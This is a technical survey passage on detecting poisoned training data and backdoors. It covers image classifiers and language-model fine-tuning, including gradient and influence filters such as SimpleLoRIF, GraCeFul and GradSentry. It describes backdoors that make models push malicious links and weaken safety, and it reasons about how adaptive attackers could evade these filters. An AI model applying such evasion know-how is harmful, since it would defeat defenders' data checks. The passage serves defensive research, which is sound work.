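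On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, confusion training caught 96.2% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 96.0% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons. On GTSRB, it caught 98.3% and 94.2%, respectively. After retraining, neither attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time on either dataset. Confusion training wrongly flagged 1.6% to 3.5% of the clean data, which on CIFAR-10 is well over a thousand images.

These tests used 2,000 clean pictures. With only 250, confusion training still caught 92.7% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 84.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons, but it discarded 21.4% and 17.2% of the clean data, respectively. Test accuracy stayed near 92%, so a defender with plenty of data might accept that loss. The method also needs a network that trains easily. It was unstable with VGG-16 and with DenseNet-121, a much deeper network.

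*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports two more weaknesses in confusion training. It missed all the poisons in Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor whose trigger closely resembles the ordinary features of the attacker's chosen class. It also missed all the poisons when they made up half of the data, which Pan and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for small numbers of poisons.

The ASSET detector trains a model to lower a loss on a small clean set while raising it on the suspect data. The two effects roughly cancel for clean examples, but poisons are affected mainly by the second, so they end up with a high loss. When there are few poisons, the clean examples in the suspect data can mask their effect, so an inner step first selects the most suspicious examples and raises the loss only on those. Across seven backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET caught 95.8% of the poisons on average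 and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the clean data. It caught 92.0% of the Narcissus poisons, although there were only 25.

Those seven attacks did not include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, later tested ASSET on Adaptive-Blend. It caught 97.2% of the poisons but also flagged 39.5% of the clean data. This result may be due more to their set-up than to ASSET, because in the same experiments ASSET caught only 3.2% of the BadNets poisons, while Pan and colleagues had reported 99.5%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that using a different network may have affected ASSET's performance.

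### Newer detectors

By 2025, researchers were using Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch as standard tests. *TED-LaST* (2025) compares activations from all of a network's convolutional and linear layers with those of 200 clean images per class. It achieved at least 94.0% precision and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 92.9% against both attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. These tests used ResNet-20, the network on which SPECTRE had failed.

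However, TED-LaST was tested on 1,000 poisoned and 1,000 clean examples, and poisons are much rarer in a real training set. At 94% precision in that test, the detector flags about 6 clean examples for every 94 poisons. If only 0.3% of the examples were poisons and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 21 clean examples for every poison it caught, and precision would be about 4.5%. A defender might still accept that, since it would mean discarding around 6% of the clean data.

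*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes a defence that compares the suspicious model's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The researchers assumed an attacker who knew the defence. They applied Adaptive-Blend's idea of hiding half of the trigger's pieces to a different trigger, and also varied the trigger's strength. With 5% of the data poisoned, many poisons with weak triggers passed the filter, but it caught most of those with strong triggers. Whether this filtering is enough depends on how many weak poisons the attacker can add.

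*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a trained model contains a backdoor. The method performed well against Adaptive-Blend and remained effective against a variant in which the trigger increasingly overlaps with the natural features of the attacker's chosen class. A defender could use a detector like this to decide when to look for poisons, but would need another method to find them.

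Good results on Adaptive-Blend show that a detector doesn't depend on poisoned and clean data forming separate clusters. But most of these tests reused poisons designed against older detectors, so they don't show whether the detector can resist an attacker who targets it. The CLIP-based defence is an exception because it was tested against an attack adapted to it. Tramèr and colleagues found similarly weak tests of defences against adversarial examples.

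### Similar representations, different gradients

If the model represents poisons much like clean data, a detector that compares gradients may still be able to tell them apart. In the final layer, the gradient of the usual classification loss has a simple form:

g(x) = (p − y) φ(x)ᵀ

φ(x) is the representation, p lists the model's predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the example's label and 0 for every other class. The gradient is therefore the model's error combined with the representation. The cosine between two such gradients is the cosine between the errors multiplied by the cosine between the representations.

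Two triggered pictures can have identical representations even if one is labelled "bird" and the other "cat". If a two-class model gives each picture a 60% probability of "bird" and 40% of "cat", the errors are (−0.4, 0.4) for the picture labelled "bird" and (0.6, −0.6) for the one labelled "cat". These errors point in opposite directions, so the cosine between the gradients is −1, although the cosine between the representations is 1. An influence detector should therefore easily distinguish payload poisons from the correctly labelled pictures that help to hide them.

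Payload poisons are harder to tell from real birds, because both have the label "bird". If their representations were identical, the model would give them the same probabilities and their final-layer gradients would match. But a small difference in representation can produce a large difference in error. Suppose a real bird is at (1, 0.2), a poison is at (1, 0), and the final layer computes the log-odds of "bird" over "cat" as 23 times the second coordinate. The cosine between the representations is 0.98, but the model gives "bird" a probability of 99% for the real bird and 50% for the poison, so the poison's gradient is about 50 times as long.

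This difference in length would affect TracInCP scores but not GAS scores. In a two-class model, the cosine between the two final-layer gradients would still be 0.98, so GAS would have to distinguish the examples using gradients from other layers or from earlier in training. Gradients in earlier layers depend on how the network computes the final representation, and it probably does so differently for a triggered cat than for a real bird.

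Yuan and colleagues' detector, AGPD, measures how a class's score would change if the activations in a layer changed, and compares the direction of this gradient with that of a known clean example. For ordinary attacks such as BadNets and Blend, these gradients separated poisons from clean data better than the activations did. AGPD caught 89.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.33% of the clean data.

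That test was easier than the original one because poisons made up 10% of the data, or about 5,000 pictures, far more than the number at which Qi and colleagues saw the disguise begin to fail. SCAn, which had caught none of the poisons in the original experiments, caught 99.2% of them in this test. AGPD uses gradients with respect to activations, whereas influence detectors use gradients with respect to parameters, so we can't infer from AGPD's success how well GAS or TracInCP would do.

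The correctly labelled pictures might even make the payload poisons easier for some influence methods to find. Ordinary poisons often get low scores because of the low-loss penalty. Adaptive-Blend makes the backdoor harder to learn, so detectors that look for unusually low loss early in training do badly against it. If the loss on its payload poisons stays higher for longer, their gradients stay larger too, and TracInCP should give them higher scores.

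An influence detector also has the target, which the clustering detectors lack. The gradient of a test picture with the full trigger may help reveal the small difference that the linear classifier could find only with the true labels. But the full trigger differs from the partial triggers in the training data, which could reduce each poison's alignment with the target.

It is unclear whether anyone has run GAS, TracInCP or influence functions on these poisons. The comparisons by Qi and colleagues and by Yuan and colleagues include no influence-based detector. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on backdoors in which every triggered training picture had the attacker's label, so we can't infer from their results how well it ranks poisons when other triggered pictures train the model not to predict that label.

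## Gradient and influence filters for language-model fine-tuning data

Most of the detectors described so far work on classifiers, which choose one label from a short list. Language models write whole answers, and an attacker may want to change a model's general behaviour rather than its prediction on one input. Several filters for language-model data catch nearly every poisoned example in their published tests, but those tests rarely include an attacker who knows the filter.

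### What changes with language models

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, often pairs of instructions and answers. The loss on an example combines the model's errors on every token of the answer, so the example's gradient is also a sum over tokens. If only a few tokens produce the effect the attacker wants, the other tokens can dominate the sum, as may have happened in Weckbecker and colleagues' tests on subliminal learning.

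The gradients are also very large. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one example's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a million examples would need 14 petabytes. Filters therefore compress the gradients or compute them for only part of the model, and both methods lose information.

The defender may also have no obvious target. GAS compares training examples with one suspicious prediction, but no single input represents a broad behaviour such as complying with harmful requests. A defender can instead collect many unsafe responses and look for training examples with similar gradients. Other filters use no target and look for training examples with unusual gradients.

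### Harmless text with a harmful effect

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests even if the data contain nothing harmful and nobody has poisoned them. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Luxi He and colleagues traced much of this effect to a small part of the data. They used gradients to choose 100 benign-looking examples. Fine-tuning on these examples led to an attack success rate of over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples.

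An example can therefore look harmless as text but not in gradient space. If an attacker chooses examples because their gradients align with those of harmful responses, a defender who makes the same comparison should rank them near the top. To pass both text and gradient filters, an attacker would need harmless-looking examples that weaken safety without that alignment. We cannot tell from He and colleagues' result whether enough of them exist.

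### How SimpleLoRIF compresses a gradient

Reddy and colleagues built SimpleLoRIF to make this comparison on datasets of about a million examples. It simplifies an earlier attribution method called LoRIF.

The gradient for a layer's weight matrix in a language model is a sum over tokens, in which each term combines the token's input activations with the gradient at the layer's output. SimpleLoRIF uses fixed random matrices to shrink each of the two to 32 numbers per token before combining them. This gives a 32 × 32 table without building the full gradient. Random projections of this kind preserve dot products on average, so similar gradients tend to stay similar.

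SimpleLoRIF then approximates the table by a single column of 32 numbers, u, multiplied by a single row of 32 numbers, v. This is a rank-one approximation, and it reduces the storage for each layer from 1,024 numbers to 64. The similarity between examples z and z′ is:

similarity(z, z′) = Σ_ℓ [u_ℓ(z) · u_ℓ(z′)] × [v_ℓ(z) · v_ℓ(z′)]

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that the filter uses and exactly equals the dot product of the two approximated gradients. To filter data, Reddy and colleagues also divide by the gradients' lengths, which turns the score into a cosine and should avoid the low-loss penalty that affects TracInCP. They leave out LoRIF's version of the inverse Hessian because they only need to rank examples, not predict the effect of removing one.

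The calculation covers only the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up most of a language model. Computing gradients starts at the output and works backwards, so it can stop after those four. This cut the computing time by 91.5%. Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by checking whether the similarities could identify the maths test questions that a model had newly learned to answer. Two blocks did noticeably worse, and six or eight did little better. They did not tune this choice on poisoned data.

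If each block has seven weight matrices, as is common, the filter stores 1,792 numbers per example. Eight Nvidia H100 graphics cards took about an hour to process all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

### Insecure code and an AUC of 0.604

Reddy and colleagues first tested SimpleLoRIF on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. The code examples don't contain those answers, so the connection is hard to see in the text.

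The test used 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. Reddy and colleagues took two models already fine-tuned on the insecure code, one Qwen and one Mistral, and collected harmful answers each gave to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored every code example by its average gradient similarity to those answers.

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen insecure example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. The AUC was 0.604 for Qwen and 0.865 for Mistral. These numbers aren't comparable with AUPRC, which is the area under a different curve.

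The next table shows what these values mean for a filter, assuming the scores of insecure and secure examples follow bell curves of equal width. It gives the share of insecure examples a defender would catch if the filter also deleted 1% or 20% of the secure ones.

| AUC | Caught by deleting 1% of secure examples | Caught by deleting 20% of secure examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 1% | 20% |
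| 0.604 | 2.5% | 32% |
| 0.865 | 22% | 76% |

If a dataset contained 1,000 insecure examples and 99,000 secure ones, a filter with an AUC of 0.604 could delete 19,800 secure examples and still leave 680 insecure ones. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned examples to create their backdoors, although changing a model's behaviour broadly may take many more.

Nobody designed the insecure code to evade the filter, so the AUC of 0.604 measures how well the method works without an adversary. An attacker who knows the filter would only have to remove its small advantage over chance.

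The figures also come from models that had already trained on the insecure code. When Reddy and colleagues used the original models, the AUC was 0.552 for Qwen and 0.431 for Mistral, so the Mistral score ranked secure examples slightly higher on average than insecure ones. A defender filtering the data before training has only the original model. The higher figures are more relevant to a defender who trains on the suspect data, notices harmful answers, and looks for the cause.

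Even then, the choice of target responses matters. The fine-tuned Mistral model worked almost as well with Qwen's harmful answers (AUC 0.832), but the fine-tuned Qwen model had an AUC of 0.247 with Mistral's answers, so the secure examples usually scored higher. Reddy and colleagues did not test whether deleting the highest-scoring code would prevent emergent misalignment.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

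They did retrain models in their second experiment, where they searched Tulu 3 for examples that weaken safety. As targets, they took 43,469 unsafe responses from the public dataset SafeRLHF and grouped them into clusters. They scored each Tulu 3 example against its closest cluster and removed the highest-scoring 20%. They call the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

They then fine-tuned four models on each version of the data and attacked them with GCG, a jailbreak method that searches for text to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The next table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs. The language-model judge removed the examples whose text it rated least safe, and the "earlier gradient method" is a filter based on He and colleagues' work.

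| Model | All of Tulu 3 | Random removal | Language-model judge | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate for every model. Reddy and colleagues describe the improvement as "up to 22%", which is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. More than a third of the attacks on Qwen still worked. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, a jailbreak that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns, but those improvements were only 3 to 7 points. Scores on general ability tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

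Deleting more data did not always help. For Llama 3.2 1B, the GCG success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the filter removed up to 20% of the data, but rose to 39.0% at 40% removal. Reddy and colleagues think the filter was by then removing data that support safety. It had probably started doing so earlier, since at 20% removal it deleted 39% of WildJailbreak, a part of Tulu 3 that includes refusals of harmful requests. A refusal and a harmful answer to similar requests may have similar gradients because they share a subject.

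This experiment is good evidence that gradients can identify harmful training effects that a judge reading the text misses. It did not test poison detection, because nobody had knowingly poisoned Tulu 3. The jailbreaks targeted the finished models and did not change the training data.

An attacker who contributed data could predict the filter's scores fairly well. The unsafe responses and the model used to compute the gradients are both public, so the attacker could score each poison before submitting it. Not knowing the random projection matrices would probably make little difference, since they are meant to preserve similarities. A defender could use a secret set of unsafe responses instead, but this would help only if the poisons' similarity to one set is a poor predictor of their similarity to another.

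### GraCeFul: clustering the gradients

Other filters don't need examples of the behaviour the attacker wants. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proposes GraCeFul, which assumes that the gradients of poisoned samples form a separate group.

GraCeFul computes each example's gradient for the model's output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It keeps the 1/64 with the lowest frequencies, compresses the result to 32 numbers, and divides the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity. The defender deletes the smaller cluster before fine-tuning the model.

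Wu and colleagues chose this transform because earlier research had found that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary tasks at low frequencies. The meaning of a low frequency is less clear here, because the waves run across the gradient's rows and columns, whose order depends on how the model's designers happened to number the tokens and activations. The transform may work mainly as compression.

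The experiments used three backdoors on four question-answering datasets, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. The triggers were a few rare words, a fixed sentence, or a combination of words in different parts of the prompt. In every case the model learned to answer the question correctly and then invite the user to click a malicious link.

Without a defence, the backdoors in Llama 2 7B worked 82% to 99% of the time. After GraCeFul filtered the data, the success rate was zero in all twelve combinations of dataset and attack, and accuracy on ordinary questions changed little. GraCeFul caught at least 98% of the poisoned examples on three datasets and 87% to 89% on the fourth, WebQA. In the worst case, about 43 of WebQA's 340 poisoned examples remained, too few for the backdoor to work. The zero success rates may slightly overstate the defence's effectiveness, because Wu and colleagues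 counted an attack as successful only if the answer exactly matched the expected text.

Clustering also treats the smaller group as the poisoned one, and GraCeFul does this even when the data contains no poison. In later tests on clean data, GraCeFul deleted 48% of the WebQA dataset and 22% of CoQA.

### GradSentry: the spread of a single gradient

Those later tests come from *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a filter that scores each example separately. Like GraCeFul, the filter uses the gradient of the output layer, but it measures how many independent patterns the gradient contains.

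Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each a single column multiplied by a single row. Numbers called singular values give the strength of each pattern. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, σ₁ to σ₁₆, and divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆. The score is:

spectral entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16

The score is close to 0 when one pattern dominates and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. For example, with four singular values (so the formula uses log 4), shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give a score of 0.12, while shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92.

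SimpleLoRIF's rank-one storage keeps only the strongest pattern in each gradient. In this example, that would preserve nearly all of the first gradient's squared length but only 53% of the second's. If poisons do have more spread-out gradients, this storage may discard more of the information about them than about clean examples. However, SimpleLoRIF uses different layers, and nobody seems to have checked whether this happens.

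Zhao and colleagues argue that clean examples mostly strengthen patterns the model already has, whereas poisoned examples must also teach it to connect the trigger with the malicious output, which spreads the gradient over more patterns. GradSentry sets its threshold at the dip between two peaks in the distribution of scores, or at 0.7 if there is no clear dip, and flags every example that scores above it.

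The GradSentry experiments used the same four datasets and malicious ending as Wu and colleagues, with similar word and sentence triggers and a fourth attack that rewrites the prompt in the style of the Bible. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and no backdoor worked afterwards. It also caught every poisoned example when these made up anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data. On WebQA, only about 55% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On clean data, it deleted 10.6% of WebQA and less than 1% of each of the other datasets.

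Answer length may be a simpler explanation for these results than the one Zhao and colleagues give. The output layer's gradient is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per token. If the loss covers only the answer, the gradient for a five-token answer has at most five non-zero singular values, which limits its score to log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. A 15-token answer can score up to 0.98. According to Wu and colleagues, the clean answers in these datasets average about five tokens, and the poisons add a whole sentence. The best thresholds for Llama 2 were between 0.75 and 0.82, roughly where we would expect them if the filter were separating answers by length.

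Neither group compared its filter with one that only measures answer length. All their poisons ended with the same text, which gives their gradients a large common component and should make them easy to cluster. Reddy and colleagues note that emergent misalignment has neither a trigger nor a fixed response, so it lacks the features these filters target. The same is true of the untriggered poisons in Phantom Transfer.

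### An attacker who knows GradSentry

Zhao and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker who knows how GradSentry computes its score and sets its threshold, and which layer it uses. The attacker tries to make the gradients of the poisoned examples look more ordinary by adding normal text to the prompt and including part of the correct answer before the malicious ending. Zhao and colleagues call this gradient dilution.

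The tests covered two strengths of dilution on each of the four datasets. Without a defence, the backdoors worked between 66% and nearly 100% of the time. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, and none of the backdoors worked after filtering.

This attacker knows a lot but can do little with the knowledge, because the test required the poisons to keep the same trigger and the same malicious ending. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the ending dominates the gradient, so the attacker could not change the feature that gave the poisons away. The adaptive poisons may even have been less diluted than the ordinary ones. They contained the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer, while Wu and colleagues' poisons contained all of it. If Zhao and colleagues' ordinary poisons also contained the full answer, the adaptive ones had less normal text in their answers.

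Zhao and colleagues conclude at one point that any change that keeps a backdoor effective also keeps its gradient detectable. Their experiment can't support such a general claim, and they later limit it to the attacks they tested. They describe a stronger attacker who would search for poisons with the lowest possible spectral entropy that still keep the backdoor working, but they leave this for future research.

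Such a search would be difficult because the attacker must change text one token at a time, and each change affects both the score and the backdoor. Simply weakening the poisons would not help, since the score depends on the relative sizes of the singular values.

### Influence after reversing the meaning

Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, looks for training examples whose influence is strong and stays the same when the defender reverses the meaning of the test inputs. A favourable film review labelled "positive", for example, should push the model towards "positive" on similar test reviews. If the meaning of those test reviews is reversed, their correct label becomes "negative", and the example's influence on the correct answer should change sign. A poison that teaches the model to associate a trigger phrase with "positive" doesn't depend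 on the review's meaning in the same way, so its influence should stay the same.

Li approximated influence with EK-FAC, as did Weckbecker and colleagues. The detection test had 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment, about 33 of them poisoned. With one method of reversing the meaning, the filter caught every poisoned sentence, but its precision was only 3.5%. It must therefore have flagged about 940 sentences, which is hardly better than deleting everything.

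Li got much better results by combining six transformations, including negation, replacing words with their opposites, and paraphrasing. A version that flagged the sentences whose influence varied most between transformations caught every poison with 66% precision. Another version, which required different types of transformation to agree, caught 91% of the poisons and flagged no clean sentences.

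Li expected a poison's influence to stay the same when the meaning changes, but the first of these versions flags examples whose influence changes the most. Li suggests that different transformations interact with the trigger differently. If so, it is harder to predict which other poisons the method would catch. To check that the method didn't depend on particular transformations, Li set the thresholds with two types and tested on a third. Precision averaged 79% and recall 96%.

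Li also reports that removing the detected poisons restored the models' performance to nearly that of clean models. On one group of sentiment tasks, however, the clean, poisoned and filtered models all had 56.52% accuracy, so accuracy on those tasks could not be used to measure damage from the poisoning or recovery after filtering.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring 1,000 examples under six transformations took up to four hours on one graphics card, even with a small language model. The attacks replaced people's names with a trigger phrase, and one came from existing research. They were not designed to make a poisoned example's influence change sign as a clean example's does, which an attacker would need to do to defeat the original idea.

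### Poisoned preference data

Some fine-tuning data consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that reverse some of these preferences in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*.

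One study found that reversing 0.5% of the preferences, about 212 out of 42,500, could be enough for an attack with a trigger if the attacker selected the examples well. Earlier work on a different training method had needed 3% to 4%. Without a trigger the attack was much harder, and even well-chosen poisons might need to make up 25% of the data.

Pathmanathan and colleagues then tried several anomaly detectors from research on image classifiers. The poisons did not separate clearly from clean examples in the representation space, even when they made up 5% of the data. Clustering the gradients of the last layer also failed, because the few clusters that contained mostly poisons had only one to five examples each, and deleting them would have made little difference.

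Removing the 10% of examples with the highest loss missed most of the poisons. Removing the 10% with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisons chosen by the most effective method, but missed most of those chosen at random or by their gradients.

These gradient results are very different from GraCeFul's, and the kind of poison may explain much of this. The question-answering poisons all taught the model to write the same sentence. A reversed preference contains two ordinary answers from the dataset, and the poisons' answers share no fixed text, so the poisons' gradients may vary as much as those of clean examples. A target could help, since each poison should still push the model towards the harmful behaviour when the trigger is present, but none of the filters in this study used one.

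The attackers chose these poisons for effectiveness rather than for their ability to pass the filters, so the results show that several filters can fail without an adaptive attacker.

### Which filters have faced an adaptive attacker

The next table lists the adaptive tests of each filter. "Untested" means the filter's evaluation did not include an attack designed to evade it.

| Filter | What it looks for | Adaptive test | Attacker's knowledge | Result |
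|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleLoRIF | Gradients similar to those of unsafe responses | Untested | – | – |
| GraCeFul | A separate cluster of output-layer gradients | Untested | – | – |
| GradSentry | Gradients spread over many patterns | Gradient dilution | Score, threshold method and layer | Caught every poison |
| GradSentry | As above | Direct minimisation of the score: untested | – | – |
| Li's influence comparison | Influence that responds unusually to changes in meaning | None established | – | – |
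| Detectors for preference data | Unusual representations, gradients or losses | Untested | – | Most naive poisons already passed |

An adaptive attack on SimpleLoRIF, GraCeFul or GradSentry might be easier to plan than one on GAS, whose scores Hammoudeh and Lowd's attacker could only estimate. The first three filters can score the data before fine-tuning, using a model that may be public. An attacker with the same model could calculate a poison's GradSentry score exactly and estimate the other two closely, but would still need surrogate models to find out whether the backdoor survives training.

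## Detectors that test changes in influence or remove groups of examples

Even if an attacker gives a poison a low influence score, the poison must still help change the prediction on the target, so a defender can look for other signs of its effect. GradSentry (Zhao and colleagues) measures how many patterns a gradient contains rather than how well it aligns with a target. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) alters the target and looks for training examples whose influence then falls. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) removes groups of training examples and checks whether the bad prediction persists. Shan and colleagues tested their method against attackers who tried to defeat it, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

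### Influence that collapses

The Δ (delta) in Δ-Influence stands for a change in score. The defender starts with the trained model, its training data and one affected test input, such as a stop sign with a sticker that the model reads as a speed limit. The method has six steps:

1. Estimate the influence of every training example on the "speed limit" prediction, using EK-FAC.
2. Pair the picture with a random label and alter the image in an ordinary way, for example by blurring or rotating it.
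3. Estimate every example's influence on this altered target, and subtract its original score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with other random labels and alterations.
5. Flag the examples whose scores fell past a threshold in nearly every repetition. Allowing one exception usually worked well.
6. Delete the flagged examples and retrain the model.

Li and colleagues call the repeated fall "influence collapse". In one experiment with 125 poisons, the poisons' scores fell consistently, while the scores of the 49,875 clean examples showed no clear trend. Some clean examples' scores also fell sharply after a particular alteration, so the method uses several alterations. These repetitions aren't independent, because each one measures the change from the same original score, so a clean example with a high original score is likely to show repeated falls. If the repetitions were independent and a clean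 example's score had an even chance of falling each time, it would fall in at least seven of eight repetitions only 3.5% of the time.

If the defender changes only the label, the fall in score simplifies to the example's estimated effect on the gap between the model's raw scores for the attacker's label and the random label. A poison that pushes the model towards "speed limit" tends to widen this gap whichever other label the defender draws. A genuine picture of a speed-limit sign can widen it too, which may be why changing only the label flagged many clean examples. For a backdoor triggered by a small patch, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisons, but only 4.0% of the flagged examples were poisons. Altering the image as well raised these figures to 99.1% and 17.6%.

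A threshold of zero was generally effective. At zero, only the direction of the change matters, so Δ-Influence can still detect a poison whose score is tiny because the model has learned it confidently. This gives the method some protection against the low-loss penalty, even though EK-FAC uses the full gradient at the end of training.

### What standard influence functions missed

Li and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The three attacks were the patch backdoor, a backdoor with a faint pattern over the whole image, and Witches' Brew. Poisons made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% to 0.7% of CIFAR-100. The next table compares Δ-Influence with ordinary EK-FAC scores. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the published precision and recall.

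| Dataset and attack | Poisons found, EK-FAC | Poisons found, Δ-Influence | Clean data deleted, EK-FAC | Clean data deleted, Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% | 99.1% | 24% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 100% | 34% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 17.4% | 19.4% | 22% | 6% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% | 96.9% | 15% | 1% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% | 100% | 27% | 8% |
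| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 47.2% | 62.4% | 29% | 7% |

EK-FAC missed about a third of the patch poisons and most of the Witches' Brew poisons, even though nobody designed these poisons to evade influence functions. It found nearly all the poisons with the faint pattern, but only by deleting more than a quarter of the clean data.

After retraining, Δ-Influence brought the attack success rate below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC and Activation Clustering each did so in three. The other baselines were Spectral Signatures, TRAK (another attribution method) and a detector that looks for unusual image frequencies. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, EK-FAC also stopped all three attacks but reduced accuracy more. For the patch backdoor, test accuracy was 68.7% with EK-FAC and 79.7% with Δ-Influence.

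The comparison doesn't include GAS or any other renormalised score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement a simple cosine score would have achieved. Li and colleagues also tuned the detectors' thresholds by measuring how well the detectors found poisons in validation data. A real defender usually has no labelled poisons to tune on and might choose worse thresholds.

Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 97 of the 500 poisons, but deleting everything it flagged stopped the attack. When Li and colleagues deleted only the other 403 poisons, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisons caused nearly all of the attack's effect and that the method found those. That is plausible, but the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, and deleting these may have helped to change the prediction. Deleting only the 97 poisons would have tested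 their explanation more directly.

### Evading a test of change

When the threshold is zero and the defender allows one exception, a poison escapes Δ-Influence only if its score stays the same or rises in at least two repetitions. This looks difficult for a strong poison, because its score falls whether or not the altered picture keeps the feature that the model associates with the poison. If the feature remains, the new label reverses the poison's influence. If the alteration destroys the feature, the influence drops towards zero.

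Weak poisons are a bigger problem. If each poison shifts its score by only a tenth of a standard deviation, as in the earlier dilution example, chance largely determines whether the score falls. With eight independent repetitions, the filter would flag about 6% of these poisons and 3.5% of the clean examples. An attacker could also exploit errors in EK-FAC by disguising the poisons' gradients at the end of training.

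The closest adaptive test comes from a different setting. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) describes a detector that transforms a suspicious input and checks how consistent the model's outputs remain. The attacker controlled training and tried to give triggered and clean images the same consistency. The attack partly evaded the detector but lost much of its strength. An attacker who can only contribute data would have less control over this consistency, though the result may not carry over to detectors that test changes in influence.

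### Removing a group to see whether it was needed

Shan and colleagues treat poisoning as a group effect and ask whether the bad prediction would persist without a whole cluster of training examples. They aim to trace an attack to its source after it has succeeded, so they want few false positives, because a false positive could lead the defender to accuse an innocent data supplier.

The defender first computes each training example's gradient in the model's final layer, using equal probabilities for all classes in place of the example's label. These equal probabilities represent a model that has learned nothing from the example, and they also avoid the low-loss penalty. With ten classes, if the model is almost certain of the training label, its error is near zero when measured against that label, but about 0.9 on that class when measured against equal probabilities. A poison that the model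 has learned confidently therefore still has a large gradient.

The defender next divides the examples into two clusters by their gradients. To test a cluster, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model to give every class equal probability on that cluster's examples while keeping its predictions on the rest of the data. This approximates retraining without the cluster, and Shan and colleagues call it "functional unlearning". If this doesn't raise the loss on the bad prediction, computed with the attacker's label, the defender sets the cluster aside as innocent. The defender then divides the remaining examples again and repeats the process until no more clusters can be ruled out.

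For a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the bad prediction was 0.09 before unlearning, equivalent to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (about 98%), while unlearning the poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (about 0.1%). This difference is large enough that an approximation to retraining can identify the poisoned cluster.

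Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering photographs, faces and malware, and traced 1,000 successful attacks for each. Precision averaged 98.4% to 99.8%, and recall 96.8% to 99.9%. A traceback took 2 minutes to 3.5 hours on one graphics card. By comparison, influence functions had less than 69% precision and recall on the CIFAR-10 patch backdoor, and on the much larger ImageNet dataset they had not finished after 15 days on four cards.

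The poisons that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In a face-recognition attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, leaving the missed poisons out of a new attack lowered its success rate by an average of 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisons.

In the backdoor attacks on images and faces, poisons made up 10% of the training data. At that share, FIT's outlier test can fail, but there is a large group for clustering to find. The clean-label attacks used fewer poisons and were harder to separate. Among them, Bullseye Polytope, a later version of the convex-polytope attack, needed 10.7 rounds of clustering on average, compared with 3.2 for the patch backdoor on the same dataset.

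### Attackers who tried to defeat the traceback

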